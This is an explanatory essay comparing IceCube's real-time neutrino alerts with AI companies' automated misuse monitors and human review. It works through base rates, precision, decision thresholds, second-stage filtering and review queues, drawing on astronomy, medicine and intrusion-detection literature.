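# Fast automated alerts that trigger costly follow-up: IceCube's telescope alerts and human review of AI misuse

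## Two kinds of automated alert and the checks they set off

An automated alert is a message that a machine sends when something may need checking, before any person has confirmed it. The detector runs day and night and uses very few resources to examine each new item. An alert triggers a follow-up check, which takes an hour of telescope time or a trained person's attention, and both are scarce. The follow-up often has to start before anyone is sure there is anything to find, because the evidence may fade or the harm may happen in the meantime.

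IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, sends astronomers a rough position on the sky within about a minute of a promising event, and the people who run telescopes decide whether to interrupt their plans. AI companies face a similar choice. Their misuse monitors are automated systems that examine conversations and accounts for signs of harmful use, and a person must then investigate what the monitors flag. The two practices developed separately and nobody seems to have compared them at length, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an inference from each field's own record.

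Both fields have too little capacity to check their alerts. Kocevski, Margutti and colleagues (2026) write in the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper*, a planning document for the astronomy of short-lived events, that discovery used to limit the field and follow-up now does. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope, will issue up to 10 million alerts a night. In AI, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, too many for any plausible staff to have studied most of the cases closely.

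### Why astronomers chase neutrinos

A neutrino is a subatomic particle with no electric charge and almost no mass, and it rarely interacts with anything. According to IceCube's *Glashow Event FAQ*, a light-year of lead would stop only half of the neutrinos that the Sun produces. This makes neutrinos very hard to detect, but also useful, because they cross the universe in straight lines.

Neutrinos may help to show where cosmic rays come from. Cosmic rays are high-energy protons and atomic nuclei that strike the Earth from space. Physicists have known about them since 1912 but still don't know where most of the energetic ones originate. Because cosmic rays are electrically charged, magnetic fields bend their paths, so the direction they arrive from reveals little about their source. But whatever accelerates them should also make neutrinos, as the fast particles run into nearby matter or light.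 An astronomer who traces a neutrino back to an object has therefore probably found a cosmic accelerator. IceCube announced in 2013 that it had discovered high-energy neutrinos from space. Two galaxies are now the best-supported individual sources. *Prompt Searches for Very-High-Energy γ-Ray Counterparts to IceCube Astrophysical Neutrino Alerts* (Abhir, Biland and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each contributes no more than about 1% of these neutrinos. The origin of most of the rest is still unknown.

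IceCube consists of 5,160 light sensors on 86 cables, spread through a cubic kilometre of clear ice. When a neutrino hits an atom in or near that volume, the collision produces charged particles that give off a faint blue light. Computers work out the direction of travel from when the light reached each sensor. Neutrinos can arrive from any direction, including up through the Earth, so the detector covers the entire sky at once. *The IceCube Realtime Alert System* (Aartsen, Ackermann and colleagues, 2016) reports that the detector runs more than 99% of the time.

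Most telescopes have to be pointed because they see only a small part of the sky at a time. Even the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey telescope in California with an unusually wide view, covers 47 square degrees at once, or roughly 1/900 of the sky's approximately 41,000 square degrees. The planned camera on NASA's Roman space telescope covers 0.28 square degrees. Alerts from a detector that views the whole sky can be used to point such telescopes, provided the alerts are not too frequent. *IceCube* (2011), an early overview of the project, already states that the alert rate must be tolerable for the telescopes that receive the alerts.

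Speed matters because some possible neutrino sources fade quickly. Stein, Reusch and colleagues (2022), in *Neutrino follow-up with the Zwicky Transient Facility* (ZTF), searched for several kinds of source. The afterglow of a gamma-ray burst, a brief and very violent explosion, becomes too faint for ZTF to detect within hours, so a telescope that starts observing a day late misses it. The same delay matters very little for a tidal disruption event, in which a black hole tears a star apart, because the event can shine for several hundred days.

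The supernova of 1987 is the standard example of what happens without an alert. Its neutrinos reached the Earth about two hours before anyone saw its light. Several detectors recorded them, but no system analyzed the data as they came in, so physicists found the signal on archived tapes only after astronomers had announced the supernova. Kocevski and colleagues note that nobody observed the first flash, which occurs when the blast breaks through the star's surface.

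### What a misuse monitor looks for and what a reviewer does

OpenAI's monitoring tools, listed in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), include classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known forbidden files. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and *Building safeguards for Claude* describes them as designed to detect specific types of policy violation.

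The violations range from scams to the possible planning of an attack. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reports banning a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. A single message is seldom enough to identify either kind of violation, and OpenAI says it focuses on patterns of behaviour over isolated exchanges, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*.

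When a monitor flags material, it goes to human review, in which a trained person reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant account history. The reviewer may dismiss the flag as harmless or low-risk. If the user has broken the rules, the company can warn the user or restrict or ban the account. OpenAI lets users appeal, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. The company investigates more worrying cases further, and a few end in a referral, in which it reports the user to the police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

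A false IceCube alert wastes observing time by sending a telescope to look at an empty patch of sky. A false misuse alert wastes a reviewer's time, exposes an innocent person's private conversation, and can lead to that person being mistakenly banned or referred.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose that a monitor examines 10,000 conversations, and that in 10 of them the user really is planning harm. The monitor raises 40 flags.

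| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 32 | 9,958 | 9,990 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of real cases among everything examined, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The 32 flags on harmless conversations are false positives, alerts raised by something other than what the system is meant to detect. Precision is the share of alerts that are real, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Astronomers call it purity. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alert, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

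This monitor wrongly flags only about three in every thousand harmless conversations, but four out of five of its flags are still false because harmless conversations far outnumber real cases. If the same monitor examined 100,000 conversations containing the same ten real cases, it would raise eight correct flags and about 320 false ones, and its precision would fall to roughly 2%.

IceCube has a far worse base rate than this. Each day it detects about 275 million cosmic rays and 275 neutrinos that cosmic rays have made in the Earth's atmosphere. Neutrinos from beyond the solar system amount to a few dozen a year, so perhaps one event in several billion is the kind that astronomers want. The alert system rejects nearly all events, selecting mainly on energy because the atmospheric background falls off faster than the cosmic signal as energy rises. According to NASA's *IceCube Neutrino Observatory*,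 the guide for astronomers who receive the alerts, this selection yields about 26 alerts a year for single neutrinos with well-measured directions, and IceCube designed the better of its two alert grades for a precision of 50%. The selection also lowers recall, because a cosmic neutrino of modest energy looks just like an atmospheric one and raises no such alert.

Neither quantity is easy to measure. A reviewer who read all 40 flagged conversations in the table could calculate the precision, if every judgement were correct, but would not find the two missed cases, which are among the 9,960 conversations that nobody opened. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes this kind of expert review, which happens only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Misses have to be found some other way, such as through reports from other users. Even precision is hard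 to measure for IceCube, because a single neutrino has no feature that identifies its origin, and the probabilities IceCube states come from simulations.

An alert about AI misuse can be "real" in two senses. OpenAI asks its reviewers whether the activity breaks its policies and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. If a user writes abusive threats without intending to act on them, the flag is correct on the first question and a false positive on the second. Any figure for a misuse monitor's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question the reviewers were answering.

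### What is coarse in each alert

IceCube measures the time of a neutrino event very precisely. Aartsen and colleagues found that the sensors' timing is good to about a nanosecond. The direction is much less certain. For the events that IceCube prefers to announce, which leave a long straight track of light in the ice, the error is typically up to about a degree, or roughly twice the width of the full Moon. For events that leave a compact ball of light, the error is 10 to 15 degrees.

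Astronomers express this uncertainty as a localisation region, a patch of sky that should contain the neutrino's origin with a stated probability, usually 90%. *Lepto-hadronic modeling of blazars associated with well-reconstructed high-energy neutrino events* (2026) collects 394 such regions from 14 years of data. They range from 0.15 square degrees, slightly less than the area of the full Moon, to 721. A new reconstruction method, in use since September 2024, cut the median from 6.2 square degrees to 1.3, according to Kocevski and colleagues. Even a small region can contain objects that need checking. Stein and colleagues searched 154 square degrees while following up 24 neutrinos, and their software picked out 172 objects for a person to look at, or about one per square degree.

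The first position can also be so far off that a telescope pointed at it misses the corrected position. IceCube sent its first public alert on 27 April 2016, 81 seconds after the neutrino arrived, and VERITAS, a group of gamma-ray telescopes in Arizona, observed the reported spot that night. The next day IceCube revised the position by about 2.6 degrees. *Multimessenger studies with the VERITAS Atmospheric Cherenkov Observatory* (2016) reports that the new position lay outside the area the telescopes had covered.

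A misuse flag, by contrast, identifies the exact account and the words that set it off, so the reviewer has no region to search. It may be less clear who is at the keyboard, and one person can hold several accounts. The flag's main weakness is that it gets the user's intent wrong or leaves it open. People bring up violence in ChatGPT through fiction, history, politics and personal fear, and a novelist's question about a weapon can match a would-be attacker's word for word. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance."

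The two kinds of vagueness probably need different remedies. IceCube can improve a position by running a slower calculation on the light it has already recorded, and it sends a corrected notice some hours later. Reading one ambiguous message more slowly may not help much, because the message doesn't contain the missing fact. To settle the question, the reviewer needs more material, such as earlier conversations, and so has to look further into the user's private life. IceCube also publishes a 90% region, which shows how wrong its first estimate is likely to be. OpenAI's account of its review doesn't mention anything similar for intent.

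### Three delays behind the word "fast"

Claims about fast alerts often leave out where the latency measurement starts and ends. At least three intervals matter: from the event to the alert, from the alert to the check by a person or telescope, and from that check to any action in the outside world.

*Results from IceCube* (2019) gives a median of 33 seconds from event to alert. The time from alert to check depends on the telescope. The H.E.S.S. gamma-ray telescopes in Namibia can turn to a new position automatically, and *H.E.S.S. realtime follow-ups of IceCube high-energy neutrino alerts* (2023) reports a fastest response of under 70 seconds. A response that fast requires a dark night, good weather and a source above the horizon. ZTF took its first image a median of 12.2 hours after the neutrino, so an instant alert from IceCube would shorten its typical wait by about a thousandth. Some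 of the wait was deliberate, since Stein and colleagues preferred to have the corrected position, which takes two hours or more. Most of the rest came from daylight, weather and the Earth's rotation, and for a fifth of the alerts the wait exceeded 24 hours.

In the best-known case, the problem was the last interval, from check to action. In September 2017, the Fermi space telescope had data showing a galaxy flaring in gamma rays inside a neutrino's localisation region. The Fermi team took several days to officially announce the flare, a delay that Kocevski and colleagues name as the campaign's main shortcoming. As a remedy, IceCube's first notices now include an automatic comparison with known Fermi sources, so a routine part of the assessment arrives with the alert. A person still has to judge whether a coincidence means anything, because no single statistic covers all the kinds of source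 that might be responsible.

The time taken to detect misuse has no clear starting point, unlike the time taken to detect a neutrino, which arrives at one instant. OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless alone and become worrying only as part of a pattern across one long conversation or several. The monitor may therefore raise its flag weeks after the first relevant message, even if every part of the system worked quickly. OpenAI does not say how long a flag waits for a reviewer. Once a reviewer finds an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately, but a possible referral to the police first goes through the deeper investigation. A company can therefore detect misuse within seconds and still reach the police days later, and the flag may spend most of that time waiting for review.

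## When a quick, imprecise alert justifies a costly check

An alert that is probably false can still be worth checking if finding a real case is valuable enough to justify the resources spent checking false ones.

Let p be the probability that the alert is real, B the benefit of checking a real case, c the cost of the check, and h the harm that the check does to an innocent target. Checking a real case gains B − c, and checking a false one loses c + h. On average a check therefore gains

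p(B − c) − (1 − p)(c + h),

which is positive when

p > (c + h) / (B + h).

Suppose B = 1,000 and c = 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. A telescope that looks at an empty patch of sky harms nobody, so h = 0 and an alert justifies follow-up if its chance of being real is above a threshold of 0.1%. If a reviewer reads a stranger's private conversation, h might be 10, and the threshold rises to about 1.1%. If the police come to the stranger's door, h might be 500, and the threshold is about 33%. A flag with a 5% chance of being real would then justify reading the conversation but not calling the police.

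The answer depends heavily on B, the value of stopping an attack. Someone who sets B at 10,000 instead of 1,000 would call the police at a 4.8% chance that the flag is real. Two people can therefore agree on that chance and still disagree about whether to refer the case.

Doctors have used the same rule for decades to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing their B with our B − c and their H with our c + h gives the formula above.

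### Why most flags are false

The threshold is only useful to someone who knows p. For a flag chosen at random, p is the monitor's precision, and Bayes' rule gives it from three other quantities:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The false-positive rate here is the share of harmless items that raise an alert. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is a real case, and the monitor catches 90% of real cases but also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Ten million conversations would contain 100 real cases. The monitor would flag 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, so its precision would be about 0.9%. With the values above, that precision is high enough to justify reading the flagged conversations if reading harms nobody, but slightly too low if h = 10.

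Better recall hardly raises precision. A monitor that caught every real case would have a precision of 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise precision to about 8%. To reach the 33% at which a call to the police made sense, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 2 harmless conversations in every 100,000.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of hackers. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real,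 and he wrote that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off." He reviewed published test results for several detectors and found some with false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Those detectors are now obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

Axelsson's remark also points to a conflict with the threshold formula, which can justify checking alerts even when 99% of them are false. He doubted that people would keep checking them. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device once half its alarms were false, though he knew of no experiments on computer security staff. If he was right, p also has to be high enough for the person to keep paying attention, whatever the values of B, c and h.

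### Choosing how much evidence should raise an alert

A monitor's false-positive rate is partly a choice. Most detectors produce a score, and someone decides how high the score must be to raise an alert. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, describes this choice. The scores of real and harmless cases overlap, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also raises more false alerts.

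Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), illustrate this with breast X-rays. In their example, a radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the same radiologist, no better at reading X-rays, lowers the cut-off to 2%, she finds 95 of the cancers but alarms 50 of the healthy women.

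The best cut-off depends on the base rate as well as on costs and benefits. Swets and colleagues give a formula for it, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). It specifies how many times likelier a score must be to come from a real case than from a harmless one before it should raise an alert. In the notation used here, the required ratio is

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (c + h) / (B − c).

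With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and h = 10, the ratio is about 1,100, far above the cut-offs people use in practice, which Swets and colleagues put between about 1/5 and 5. The monitor in the Bayes example flags 90% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless ones, so a real case is 900 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. That ratio is an average across all its flags, so the lowest-scoring flags must fall below 1,100, while the highest-scoring ones may be well above it. The company should therefore raise the cut-off rather than abandon the monitor.

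Swets and colleagues also note that one probability can have several cut-offs, each triggering a stronger action than the last. A misuse team could set one for reading a conversation, another for banning the account and a third for making a referral, and would re-estimate p after each step.

The highest of these, 33%, may be hard to reach. Swets and colleagues describe one of the better statistical rules for predicting violence, which researchers built after coding 134 risk factors from the files and interviews of over 900 people leaving psychiatric hospitals. Of the patients the rule classed as high-risk, 44% committed a violent act within 20 weeks. That is above 33%, but violence was far more common among these patients than it can be among chatbot users, and the researchers knew much more about them than a reviewer learns from a conversation.

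### Acting now or waiting for a second stage

Besides checking an alert at once or not checking it, a system can run a slower automatic test first and send only the alerts that pass to a person or a telescope. This reduces wasted checks but delays the checks on real cases.

Suppose that the benefit of a check falls with delay as B × exp(−t/T), where t is the delay and T is the time it takes the benefit to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The second stage takes time d, removes a share s of the false alerts, and keeps all the real ones. Waiting then saves (1 − p)s(c + h) on average and loses pB(1 − exp(−d/T)), so it is the better choice when

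(1 − p)s(c + h) > pB(1 − exp(−d/T)).

Suppose a second stage takes one hour and removes 90% of false alerts, with T = 24 hours, h = 0, and B and c as before. If p = 50%, waiting loses 20.4 and saves 0.45, so acting at once is much better. If p = 1%, waiting loses 0.41 and saves 0.89, so waiting is better. The two choices are equally good at p = 2.2%.

That break-even point depends strongly on T and h. The table shows the probability above which acting immediately is better than waiting for the same one-hour test.

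| Time for the benefit to fall to 37% | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 1.5% | 42% |
| 24 hours | 2.2% | 20% | 92% |
| 30 days | 39% | 88% | 99.7% |

A larger B favours speed. With B = 10,000, T = 24 hours and h = 0, the break-even point falls from 2.2% to 0.2%. A larger h favours waiting, so when a check does serious harm to innocent people, spending an hour removing false alerts is worth it unless the alert is almost certainly real or the benefit will disappear within hours.

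By the same formula, a telescope that waits two hours for IceCube's corrected position loses well under a thousandth of B if the source is a tidal disruption event, but 28% of B if it is an afterglow with T = 6 hours.

Some alerts are too weak to justify a check even after the second stage. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer argue that a doctor should do nothing below one probability, treat without further tests above a higher one, and test first in between. With h = 10 and T = 24 hours, the numbers used here give cut-offs of about 0.1% and 20%. The monitor with 0.9% precision, whose flags narrowly failed to justify an immediate reading, falls well between them. The second stage would raise its precision to about 8%, and reading the surviving flags would clearly be worthwhile.

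Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a 1982 result by Mehrez and Stulman that, under certain conditions, perfect information has its greatest expected value when the decision maker is indifferent between the options. The same holds for the choice to check or ignore an alert. With h = 10, learning immediately and for free whether an alert is real would be worth 10.9 at the 1.1% threshold, but only 5.5 at p = 50% and 1.0 at p = 0.1%.

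These results assume that the second stage never discards a real case. If it discards one in twenty, its advantage at p = 1% and h = 0 disappears, because waiting then loses as much as it saves (0.89). If it discards one in ten, acting at once is clearly better. Discarding 5% of real cases does more harm here than the hour's delay, so a company choosing a second stage should probably worry more about its recall than its speed.

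### How the benefit fades

Horvitz and Rutledge, in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), built exponential decay into Protos, an experimental program that gave advice on medical emergencies. Protos approximated the probability of a diagnosis in successive steps, estimating at each one whether further calculation was worth the delay to the patient. In one example, the choice was between dangerous ventilation therapy for a life-threatening breathing problem and simpler care for a minor reaction. Protos calculated for 20 seconds and advised against the dangerous treatment. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, it calculated for 40 seconds and gave the same advice, but only after proving that further calculation could not change it.

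They also show that the threshold for acting rises as the benefit of treatment decays. The threshold for reading a flag rises in the same way while the flag waits in a list. With h = 10, it starts at 1.1%, reaches 2.9% after a time T, and is about 18% after 3T. A flag worth reading on Monday may therefore not be worth the intrusion on Thursday, even if it is just as likely to be real.

Exponential decay is not the only possibility. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (1997), by Horvitz and Seiver, distinguishes urgency, where every moment of delay does some harm, from a deadline, where delay does little or no harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. If a user says he will attack a school on Friday, an hour-long second stage does almost no harm on Wednesday, but on Friday morning it might make the response too late. When nobody knows the date, a deadline can have the same effect as steady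 urgency. If the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any hour, given that it has not arrived yet, the chance of still being in time after a delay d is exp(−d/T), where T is the average time until the deadline. T can therefore stand for a guess about how long the reviewer has.

### When more evidence keeps arriving

A reviewer can often follow up more than once, because the user keeps writing. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide when to stop gathering evidence. A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a rule for collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, at error risks the investigator set beforehand.

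Under this rule, the investigator calculates how many times more likely each new observation is if the alert is real than if it is false, and multiplies these ratios together. The investigator treats the alert as real if the product passes an upper limit, dismisses it if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps observing. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, of all tests with the same error risks, this one needs the fewest observations on average.

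Suppose a flag starts with a 1% chance of being real, and each further worrying sign is five times more likely to come from a real case than from a harmless one. One sign raises the probability to about 5%, two raise it to 20%, and three raise it to 56%. Only the third raises it above the 33% threshold for calling the police. If the reviewer instead finds two reassuring signs, each five times more likely to come from a harmless user, the probability falls to 0.04%, and the reviewer can stop reading.

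When the base rate is low, the upper limit for the product of likelihood ratios needs to be much stricter than it may seem. An investigator who accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction would set the limit at about 19. But if the initial probability is 1%, a product of 19 raises it to only 16%.

Wald's test minimizes the number of observations but ignores the time between them. That time matters little to an inspector taking items off a production line, but a lot to a reviewer whose next piece of evidence may arrive in an hour or in a month. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this for computer intrusions by calculating the best time to wait before acting on an alarm. The exact solution is difficult to use in practice, so the paper also tests a simpler rule that looks only one step ahead. In simulations, the simpler rule did better than both acting on Bayes'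 rule alone and acting after a fixed number of alarms. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) similarly concludes that, for decisions in general, delay is worthwhile when the alternatives are initially hard to tell apart and the downside of waiting is fairly small.

### How a queue can cancel the gain from a fast alert

The calculations above assume that a reviewer can take each alert immediately. In practice, alerts queue for the same reviewers, and a long enough wait can cancel out the time saved by a fast monitor.

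In the simplest model, flags arrive at random, a single reviewer takes them in order, and reading times vary randomly around an average. Let λ be the number of flags that arrive per hour and μ the number that the reviewer can handle per hour. The average number of flags in the system, including the one on the reviewer's screen, is (λ/μ)/(1 − λ/μ). Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, says that this number equals λ multiplied by the average time each flag spends there. Dividing by λ gives

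time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose the reviewer can handle 10 flags an hour. If 8 arrive each hour, a flag spends an average of 30 minutes in the system. At 9 an hour the average is one hour, at 9.5 it is two hours, and at 9.9 it is ten hours. At 10 or more the queue grows without limit.

Suppose a company's monitor takes half an hour to raise a flag, and the company replaces it with one that takes a minute. The faster monitor is less selective, so flags arrive at 9.5 an hour instead of 9. Each real case reaches the review queue 29 minutes sooner but then spends an extra hour in it.

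A second stage can get real cases read sooner when the reviewer is nearly at capacity. With 9.5 flags an hour and a precision of 0.9%, an hour-long test that removed 90% of the false flags would leave about one an hour for the reviewer, who would finish each in about 7 minutes on average. A real case would then take 67 minutes in total instead of two hours. The waiting formula included the hour added by the test but not the time it saves in the queue.

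A busy queue also raises the cost of a check. When 9 flags arrive per hour, each additional flag adds a total of 9 hours to the time that other flags spend waiting. With a precision of 0.9%, B = 1,000 and T = 24 hours, that delay costs about 3 units, which raises the effective cost of checking one more flag from 1 to about 4. The alert threshold should therefore depend on how busy the reviewers are. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached the same conclusion from signal detection theory. Designers usually tuned the automatic monitor for the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting was not the best for the monitor and its human operator together, and that accounting for the operator's workload could greatly improve performance.

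Low-probability flags may not justify an interruption. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), studied when a computer should notify someone about an email. They calculated the value of notifying the person now rather than letting them find the email later, then subtracted the burden of the distraction. If a reviewer looks at the list every half hour, an immediate alert saves 15 minutes on average. For a flag with a 1% chance of being real, with B and T as above, that saving is worth about 0.1, a tenth of the burden of reading the flag. Such flags can wait in the list or arrive together in one message, which interrupts the reviewer only once.

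### What happened when hospitals reordered the queue

A monitor can also change the order in which people review cases without adding to their number. Some hospitals use software that examines scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's list. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled this in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In their basic model, the radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan to read a flagged one, so flagged scans wait only for one another. Every false positive lengthens the flagged queue, and a monitor that flagged everything would save no time.

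In the example of 9.5 arrivals an hour, moving a fifth of them to the front would cut their average time from two hours to about 7 minutes. The rest would average about two and a half hours. Thompson and colleagues found that this kind of software helps most where radiologists are busy and few, since reordering a short queue makes little difference.

Records from one medical center support this. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,252 chest scans taken before and after the center introduced software that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. For patients who had clots, the average time from scan to first report during working hours fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7. At nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans came in, the saving was 2.8 minutes and not statistically significant. The queueing model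 had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes.

This is good evidence for the model, though not conclusive. The study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The researchers also excluded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original total, because the recorded times were impossible.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) extends the model to several programs working on the same list, and warns that prioritizing flagged patients can delay those the software missed, as well as patients with other urgent conditions that no program looks for. A misuse queue would carry the same risk. If flags for planned violence always come first, a report of child abuse that no classifier scored highly may wait longer than it would have without the monitor.

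### Costs that nobody has measured

The formulas need values for B, c and h, and only c is easy to estimate. Swets and colleagues suggest that people who cannot put figures on benefits and costs should estimate only the ratio between them. The threshold can also be expressed as the number of false alarms accepted for each real case. A threshold of 33% means accepting two police visits to innocent people for each visit to a real suspect, and a threshold of 1.1% means accepting about 90 unnecessary readings for each real case. A safety team may find these numbers easier to debate than the value of h.

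Medicine has a further advantage because the patient who may benefit from a treatment is also the one it may harm. Horvitz and Rutledge could ask a decision maker what risk of instant, painless death he would accept to be cured immediately, and use the answer to estimate the harm of delay. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a term for how heavily a particular patient weighs a treatment's harms against the disease. When a company reads a conversation or calls the police, the benefit goes mainly to possible victims and the harm, h, falls on the user, so no single person's preferences can determine how to weigh one against the other.

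The definition of a real case can also lead to double counting. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic threshold fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent, because the risk of that outcome then enters both the probability and the benefit. A team reviewing misuse flags can make the same mistake. Suppose that 1% of flagged users have a real plan to attack someone, that a tenth of those would carry it out, and that preventing an attack is worth 1,000. The team can count everyone with a plan as a real case, which makes p 1% and B 100, or only those who would carry it out, which makes p 0.1% and B 1,000. If it uses 0.1% and 100, it counts the one-in-ten chance of an attack twice and values the check at a tenth of what it is worth.

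### Correlated errors and opponents who adapt

The worked example of waiting assumed that the second stage removes 90% of false alerts. A test may achieve that on a general sample but do much worse on the alerts it receives, because the false ones are cases the first stage already got wrong. If both stages are language models that react to the same violent vocabulary, both may flag a crime novelist's draft. If the second stage removed only 30% of false alerts, waiting at p = 1% and h = 0 would save 0.30 and lose 0.41, so acting at once would be better.

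Correlated signs are just as damaging when evidence accumulates. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice artificially doubles its effect. In the sequential example, three independent signs raised the probability that a flag was correct from 1% to 56%. If all three came from one ambiguous remark that the user repeated, the probability should be only about 5%, and calling the police would be a serious error.

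People who misuse AI, unlike neutrinos, may change their behaviour to avoid detection. Axelsson pointed out that intruders could study a commercial detector's rules and vary their methods to evade them. In the tests he reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. A company's recall measurement from last year may therefore be too high today, and the error is likely to be greatest for the most capable opponents.

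An opponent can also set off large numbers of alerts to overload the people who review them. *RADAMS* (2021) studies this attack and proposes making some categories of alert less noticeable, though an attacker who learned which categories those were could try to hide in them. Overloading a reviewer may take little effort. By the queue formula, if a reviewer can handle 10 flags an hour and already receives 9, fewer than one decoy an hour is enough to raise the average time a flag spends in the system from one hour to ten.

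## How IceCube issues an alert and then corrects it

IceCube sends a first notice as soon as a quick calculation finishes, then runs a slower one and sends the result as a correction. Each telescope's operators decide which notice to act on.

### From light in the ice to the first notice

Most alerts begin with a muon, a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. When a neutrino of the right type hits an atom, it can produce a muon that travels in nearly the same direction, leaving a track of light that can be kilometres long. The detector records an event whenever at least eight sensors register light within five millionths of a second. This happens about 2,700 times a second, nearly always because a cosmic ray made a muon in the atmosphere above.

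Aartsen and colleagues describe a system in which about 400 processors at the Pole share the work of estimating each event's direction and energy. Roughly 1% of events look enough like neutrinos to get a more careful calculation. The system handles events strictly in order of arrival, so a calculation that took more than about 30 seconds would delay every event behind it. In 2016 an event selected for an alert was ready to send after about 20 seconds. Bernardini (2025), in *Advancing Multi-Messenger Astronomy*, gives a median of 2 seconds for processing at the Pole.

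The next constraint is the satellite link, which in 2016 was two connections of 2.4 kilobits per second each. The computers therefore split every alert into a short message with the time, direction and energy, and a longer one with a compressed record of the light each sensor detected. According to Bernardini, the short message reaches the data center in Madison, Wisconsin, about 30 seconds after the event, and the longer one about 10 seconds later. Abhir and colleagues measured a median of 41.8 seconds from detection to public notice.

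Physicists normally inspect IceCube's data in eight-hour segments before using them, which is far too slow for an alert. Software instead compares the event rates in each ten-minute interval with their recent averages and marks the data as unreliable if the difference is too large. In a one-day example from Aartsen and colleagues, it correctly flagged a faulty power supply and a full restart of the detector. The software and the human inspectors disagree on less than 1% of the running time, and the software is slightly stricter.

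*The Next Generation of IceCube Realtime Neutrino Alerts* (IceCube Collaboration, 2019) describes three selections, and an event that passes any of them becomes an alert. The main one, which produces 86% of alerts, uses decision trees trained on simulated events to find well-measured tracks, and keeps only the most energetic. Another selects tracks at least 200 metres long that begin inside the detector, since a muon from the atmosphere has to enter from outside. The third accepts only extremely bright tracks. An event that passes more than one selection produces only one notice.

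IceCube requires more light for an alert when an event comes from the southern sky. This is because the Earth stops muons from the northern sky before they reach the South Pole, but nothing comparable blocks muons from overhead.

### The correction, the circular and the retraction

IceCube sends the first notice, Revision 0, through the General Coordinates Network (GCN), a NASA service for exchanging astronomical alerts. Larger computers in the north then test possible directions on finer and finer grids of points on the sky, calculating how well each one fits the recorded light. The result also shows how the muon lost energy along its path, which helps distinguish a track from a compact ball of light, whose direction is poorly known.

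IceCube publishes the improved position in a second notice, Revision 1, which keeps the same event number. A scientist also issues a circular, a short written report that names any gamma-ray sources of interest near the new position.

The correction usually takes a few hours, but the delay varies a lot. The circular for a Bronze alert in January 2026 came 84 minutes after the neutrino arrived (Zegarelli, 2026, *IceCube-260125A*). The one for a Gold alert in June took a little over five hours (GCN, 2026, *IceCube-260610A*), and the one for a Bronze alert in April took just over 24 hours (Vereecken, 2026, *IceCube-260425A*). If the benefit of observing an afterglow falls to 37% in six hours, as in the earlier example, a telescope that waited for the April circular would have lost 98% of that benefit.

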